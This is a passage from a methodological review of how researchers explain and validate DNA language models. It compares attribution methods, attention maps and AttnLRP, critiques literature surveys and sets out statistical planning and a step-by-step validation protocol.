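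The fifth method, the categorical Jacobian, measures how changing one position affects the model's predictions at every other position. Zhou and colleagues averaged these effects to get one score per position. The method is the closest of the five to an attention map because it starts with pairs of positions, but it measures changes in output and doesn't use attention weights. One of the models tested, HyenaDNA, isn't a transformer. The benchmark therefore tests how hard it is to explain DNA models in general, and bears on attention only indirectly.

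The methods agreed poorly. The average rank correlation between pairs of methods ranged from −0.021 to 0.373. These figures cover all positions, including many that probably have no effect and whose order is mostly noise. Agreement looks better for some pairs when only the top 20 positions are compared. Of all the positions in the top 20 of DeepLIFT, integrated gradients or both, 49% were in both. This means the two methods shared about 13 of their 20 positions, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions.

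To compare the methods with UniBind, they took the motif-length stretch with the highest total score and measured its overlap with the annotated site. The results below are for Nucleotide Transformer v3, the most accurate of the three models.

| Factor | Reason for including it | Model's accuracy | Typical overlap with the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear motif | 0.95 | Median above 0.5 for all methods |
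| MAX | Clear motif | 0.89 | Median about 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short motif | 0.94 | Median about 0.2 to 0.4, near zero for the categorical Jacobian |
| SP1 | Binds GC-rich DNA | 0.87 | Near zero for most sequences |
| TBP | Binds AT-rich DNA | 0.85 | Near zero for most sequences |

Success on CTCF is weak evidence about other factors because CTCF was meant to be an easy case. The methods did much worse on MAX, which was also meant to be easy. This is a good reason not to generalise from the many attention studies that use CTCF as their main test.

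Even the CTCF result needs to be compared with a simple baseline. Zhou and colleagues centred each sequence on the peak's summit, and UniBind keeps only sites close to the summit. A method that always chose the middle of the sequence might therefore do well, and for SP1 and TBP it would probably do better than all five methods.

The failures on SP1 and TBP may have occurred because the explanation methods missed the sites that the model uses. Or the model may rely on overall base composition, in which case a faithful explanation would miss the sites too. The deletion test doesn't distinguish between these causes. For both factors, the predicted probability stayed high as the researchers masked the top-ranked positions, whichever method they used. They conclude that no method reliably found what drives the predictions. But if the signal is spread over the whole sequence, no small set of positions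 drives them. The prediction for a fully masked sequence would help, because if that is also high, no ranking could pass the test.

Explanations of convolutional networks can be noisy too. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) shows that three attribution methods give unreliable scores for a convolutional network that predicts TAL and GATA binding almost perfectly. So a mismatch between attention and one of these methods isn't enough to show that attention is wrong.

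### Relevance propagation in DNABERT-2

LRP has done comparatively well in tests on biological sequences. *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data* (Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues, 2022) used point mutations to compare seven attribution methods and found LRP the most suitable for the task of predicting where protein synthesis starts.

The method starts with the model's output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to what they contributed:

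$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\,R_k$$

Here *R*ₖ is the relevance of neuron *k*, *a*ⱼ is the activity of neuron *j* in the layer below, and *w*ⱼₖ is the weight of the connection between them. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.8 receives 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. Unlike an attention map, LRP accounts for the values and the layers after attention.

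The rule doesn't work directly for attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. A variant called AttnLRP handles this. Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026) adapted it to two unusual parts of DNABERT-2 in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2*. They divided relevance equally between signal and gate in the layers that multiply the two, and between query and key in attention, where they treated the fixed distance term separately.

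They compared DNABERT-2 with convolutional networks explained by ordinary LRP. One task was to distinguish human promoters from random coding DNA, and the other was to distinguish fruit fly enhancers from random genomic DNA.

| | Human promoters | Fruit fly enhancers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of DNABERT-2 | 94% | 78% |
| Accuracy of the convolutional network | 84.6% | 77% |
| Concentration of relevance in DNABERT-2 (Gini index, per base) | 0.41 | 0.64 |
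| Concentration in the convolutional network | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the two explanations | Mostly positive | Close to zero |

To test faithfulness, Kurth and colleagues replaced between 1% and 50% of each sequence with unknown, random or complementary bases, starting with the most relevant parts. With unknown or complementary bases, DNABERT-2's prediction generally fell further than the convolutional network's, although the reverse was true on fly enhancers when they changed only a few bases. Replacing up to 20% of the least relevant parts had little effect on either model. AttnLRP therefore separates important from unimportant DNA.

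The paper's conclusion that the explanations are equally faithful is harder to support. The two models may differ in how sensitive they are to damaged DNA, and a model that starts out more confident can lose more confidence. Comparing AttnLRP, raw attention and random positions within DNABERT-2 would avoid this problem and show whether AttnLRP is worth the extra computation.

Much of the relevance went to the two special tokens that mark the start and end of the input, more so in longer sequences. Kurth and colleagues removed these tokens and rescaled the rest, which is sensible for finding motifs but leaves out part of what the model uses. In the DNA model GENERator, *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) found that the start token received 37.9% of the average incoming attention, 33 times the uniform share. Disabling one component of the network at that token alone raised the model's prediction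 error from 6.39 to 8.72, almost as much as disabling it everywhere. This shows that a position without any DNA can be important to a model, though not that the model needs this attention sink, because the experiment didn't change the attention weights. Removing sinks from a map may therefore improve its match with biology but make it less faithful to the model.

Kurth and colleagues grouped the relevant stretches into recurring patterns, and every pattern from DNABERT-2 matched a known motif. For promoters, these included short GC-rich motifs called GC boxes. But the promoter sequences were 62% G and C, compared with 48% for the negative sequences, so a model could do well by detecting GC-rich DNA without recognising any motif. Shuffling the bases within each GC box would help separate the two explanations, because it destroys the motif but keeps the composition. If the prediction stays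 the same, DNABERT-2 is probably responding to composition and matching the motif database by coincidence.

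## Planning, sizing and reporting a validation

### How researchers usually check explanations

Most published checks of genomic models are much less thorough than the tests described so far. Zhou and colleagues compared five explanation methods and surveyed 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. In 86% of the papers, the researchers used a single explanation method. In nearly half, they judged by eye whether the output made sense. Most showed one to three examples that agreed with known biology, typically without saying whether they had examined others. Researchers tested an explanation in the laboratory in only 2.81% of the papers, or about 100.

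Zhou and colleagues searched abstracts in Web of Science for terms such as "interpretability" and "attention mechanism", combined with terms for genomics and machine learning. They gave each full text to Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash with seven questions and ten worked examples, then had the model check its answers against the paper. One author also checked 100 random papers by hand. The model's answers matched the author's 98% of the time on average, ranging from 96% for the type of validation to 100% for the number of methods.

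High agreement is easy to reach when one answer dominates. If five of 100 papers reported a failed explanation, a program that always answered "no" would agree with the author on 95 of them. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for using generative AI in literature reviews, therefore recommends the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives such a program no credit. The check is especially weak for laboratory experiments, because a random sample of 100 papers would include only about three with any. With 4% disagreement on the type of validation, the true share of papers with laboratory experiments could easily be twice the reported 2.81%.

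A second human reader would have helped. In a small test described in *OpenExtract* (2026), two researchers agreed much more with each other than with any of three language models. Human readers make mistakes too, and *EviSearch* (2026) cites an audit of meta-analyses that could not reproduce the extracted data for 17% of clinical trials. The survey's questions were also fairly easy, since Zhou and colleagues mostly asked for categories and small counts. *ARISMA* (2026) reports that models extracting means and standard deviations from trials, a harder task, were right as little as 24% to 56% of the time.

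The search is probably a bigger limitation than how the papers were read. "Attention mechanism" in an abstract may only describe how a model is built, and Zhou and colleagues don't mention removing papers that lacked an explanation method. The search also covered RNA and protein models, but did not include the terms "attention map" or "attention weight". The percentages therefore describe explanations in computational biology broadly, and there are no separate figures for attention. Still, errors of a few percentage points would not change the main finding that most researchers use one method and show a few successes.

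### The guidelines and some objections

Zhou and colleagues sort their recommendations by effort.

| Effort | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Low, required of every study | At least three methods of different kinds and a measure of their agreement. Random scores and shuffled sequences as controls. Criteria fixed before seeing the explanations. Statistics over all test sequences |
| Moderate | Faithfulness tests against random positions. Separate results for confident and uncertain predictions, for GC-rich and AT-rich DNA, and for promoters and enhancers |
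| High | Laboratory tests of targets drawn from the whole range of scores and registered in advance, with positive and negative controls and all results published |

Researchers should work down this list and stop early if the methods strongly disagree or do about as well as random scores.

The paper also answers several defences of current practice. Some explanation methods have mathematical guarantees, but these cover properties such as whether the scores add up to the change in the prediction, not whether they find functional DNA. Experts who inspect maps by eye tend to notice what they expect, and can miss that a highlighted stretch lies just beside the binding site. An accurate model may still rely on GC content. General benchmarks don't test whether a method can find a short motif in a long sequence. Laboratory experiments provide the strongest evidence, but researchers who test only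 their most confident cases miss the failures among the rest. These answers are convincing and don't depend on the survey's exact percentages.

A biologist might object to the rule of stopping when methods disagree strongly. Zhou and colleagues give no threshold for this, and under a strict reading they would have had to stop their own benchmark, where the five methods agreed poorly but all found CTCF sites reasonably well. Some disagreement is normal because attention, gradients and mutagenesis measure different things. If one method passes a faithfulness test and finds known sites, it seems reasonable to continue with it.

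The required controls are also too weak for attention maps, because any score that favours open DNA or the middle of the window will beat random scores. The guidelines don't require checking whether the model was trained on data from the assay. A study could meet all the low-effort requirements and still present Enformer's attention to CTCF sites as a discovery, so it also needs a matched background and an independent assay.

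A laboratory that can afford to test only ten elements will want to test the ten with the highest attention, which is sensible if the goal is to find a new enhancer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for stricter statistics in this field, exempts such exploratory work. But eight successes out of ten would not show that attention helped if seven of ten similar elements with low attention also had an effect. Testing roughly 20 to 25 elements in each of the high- and low-attention groups would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 50% from one of 10%. That is a lot of elements to test one at a time, though a CRISPRi screen can easily cover them.

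### How choices multiply

Comparing each of Enformer's 88 attention maps with five assays at three cut-offs takes 88 × 5 × 3 = 1,320 tests. If attention had nothing to do with any of the assays, about 66 tests would be significant at the 5% level, and a paper that showed only the best few would look convincing.

An attention analysis involves many choices that are easy to overlook. The analysis in the paper on *TRAFICA*, a model of transcription factor binding, left out the first two layers and averaged attention over the rest. It kept nucleotides with above-average attention, required runs of at least eight of them, and used the 1,000 sequences with the highest predicted binding. Each choice is reasonable and stated in the paper, but three plausible options for each of the five would give 243 versions of the analysis.

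An attention study needs both a correction for multiple tests and an untrained model as a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result in a language model with random weights, where some internal signals correlated with whether a film review was positive, at *p* < 0.05. Correcting for multiple tests removes this result, but some effects are larger than chance and still no larger than in a network with random weights.

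The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 1,320 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.000038. A permutation test with 1,000 draws can't produce a *p*-value that low. It would need at least 26,399 draws, whereas 20 are enough for a single test at the 5% level. Bonferroni's correction is also stricter than necessary here, because neighbouring cut-offs select many of the same bins and the assays partly agree. The milder Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/1,320, the tenth smallest with ten times that, and so on. It limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results, so it suits a search for promising heads better than a final test.

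It is better to make most choices before the final test. Researchers can select the head and the cut-off on one set of chromosomes and calculate the result on others. That leaves only five tests, one per assay, so the Bonferroni threshold rises to 0.01. The split should follow whole chromosomes, as in training. *What Do Neighbors Tell About You* found that training on segments next to the test data let a fairly simple method match the best entries in a prediction contest, and that measured performance dropped dramatically once the researchers prevented such training. Attention studies could follow the example of *EpiInsula*, a model that predicts insulation scores, whose developers used chromosome 8 to choose one setting and then excluded that chromosome from every evaluation.

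Correcting for multiple comparisons changes the *p*-value but not the effect size. *Genomic language model predicts protein co-regulation and function* tested 190 attention heads against operons, which are groups of bacterial genes transcribed together. The best head's correlation of 0.44 remained significant after Bonferroni correction, but it is probably somewhat too high because it is the highest of 190 values. The developers also trained a classifier on all the heads together, which avoids having to pick one.

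Correcting for multiple tests does not fix a poor background. *Nucleotide Transformer* tested 640 heads against nine kinds of genomic element, and sensibly took its minimum attention weight of 0.3 from earlier work instead of tuning it. It corrected for the 640 heads but not for the nine elements. This matters little, because it raises the expected number of false positives per model only from 0.05 to 0.45, and in one model 117 heads were significant for introns alone. The bigger problem is that the test treats positions as independent and compares attention only with the share of the DNA that the element covers. If an element covers 5% of the DNA and a head has 100,000 high-attention positions, the head would count as significant with just 5.3% of those positions on the element.

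The last remedy is to report every locus. Ota's paper on Central Dogma Transformer III illustrates the attention profiles with "two representative genes", *CD55* and *FCGR2A*. Their Hi-C contact ratios, 2.75 and 2.08, are the highest and fourth highest of the 25, and the median is 1.30. Readers can see this only because Ota published all 25 ratios and named the three genes without data, as more papers should.

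### How many loci are enough

The same 25 ratios can help in planning a larger study. The calculation below isn't Ota's, but it uses only the published ratios. Their natural logarithms have a mean of about 0.15, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.16, and a standard deviation of about 0.50. For an 80% chance of detecting a mean *δ* with a two-sided test at the 5% level, given a standard deviation *s*, the number of loci is approximately

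$$n\approx\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2=\left(\frac{2.80\times0.504}{0.149}\right)^2\approx 90$$

With 25 genes, the chance of detecting an effect of this size was only about 30%. The lack of a clear result on the log scale is therefore weak evidence that attention and contacts are unrelated.

The required number depends heavily on the true effect and on how many tests the researchers run.

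| True ratio (geometric mean) | One test | Five tests | 1,320 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 220 | 325 | 690 |
| 1.16 | 90 | 135 | 285 |
| 1.30 | 30 | 45 | 90 |

Planning with Ota's ordinary mean of 1.30 instead of the geometric mean of 1.16 would wrongly suggest that 30 loci are enough. The geometric mean is also uncertain, so it would be safer to plan for the smallest effect that would matter biologically.

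Testing 90 loci does not necessarily require 90 new silencing experiments. Hi-C covers the whole genome, and Ota has already run the model on average unperturbed cells for a gradient analysis, so attention maps for other genes should need only computing time. The loci are independent only if their windows don't overlap. About 45 loci would be enough if finer contact data and matching for distance reduced the standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.35.

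### A protocol

This protocol runs the cheaper checks before the laboratory work, so that a weak map fails early.

| Step | What to do | Result that should stop the work or weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State whether the claim is a match with known biology, reliance by the model or new biology, and what would count against it | Stop if no result could count against it |
| 2 | List every assay in the model's training data and inputs, including those behind frozen embeddings | If the chosen assay is on the list, choose another or claim only that the map reflects the training |
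| 3 | Fix the head, cut-off and main measure on selection chromosomes | Stop if the largest weights barely exceed the uniform weight, or if each chromosome favours a different head |
| 4 | Calculate the number of test loci from the spread among the selection loci | With too few loci, report an estimate with its confidence interval and call the study exploratory |
| 5 | Register the test loci, exclusions and number of tests | Label any later change as exploratory |
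| 6 | Score the test loci by attention, distance, openness, a motif scan and an untrained copy of the model | If attention does no better than a simpler score, credit the simpler score |
| 7 | Compare high-attention positions with matched ones, allowing for runs of similar bins | If the enrichment disappears, claim only that attention follows the matched property |
| 8 | Repeat the comparison with unrelated proteins and with a retrained model | If unrelated proteins match equally well, claim only attention to regulatory DNA in general. Stop if retraining changes the map |
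| 9 | Mutate high-attention positions and equally clustered other positions, and compare the result with gradients | If the prediction moves no further for the high-attention positions, drop any claim that the model relies on them |
| 10 | For a claim of new biology, silence high-attention elements and matched low-attention ones in cells | If the two groups have similar effects, drop the claim |
| 11 | Publish the score, background and outcome for every locus | If a few loci produce the whole effect, limit the claim to those loci |
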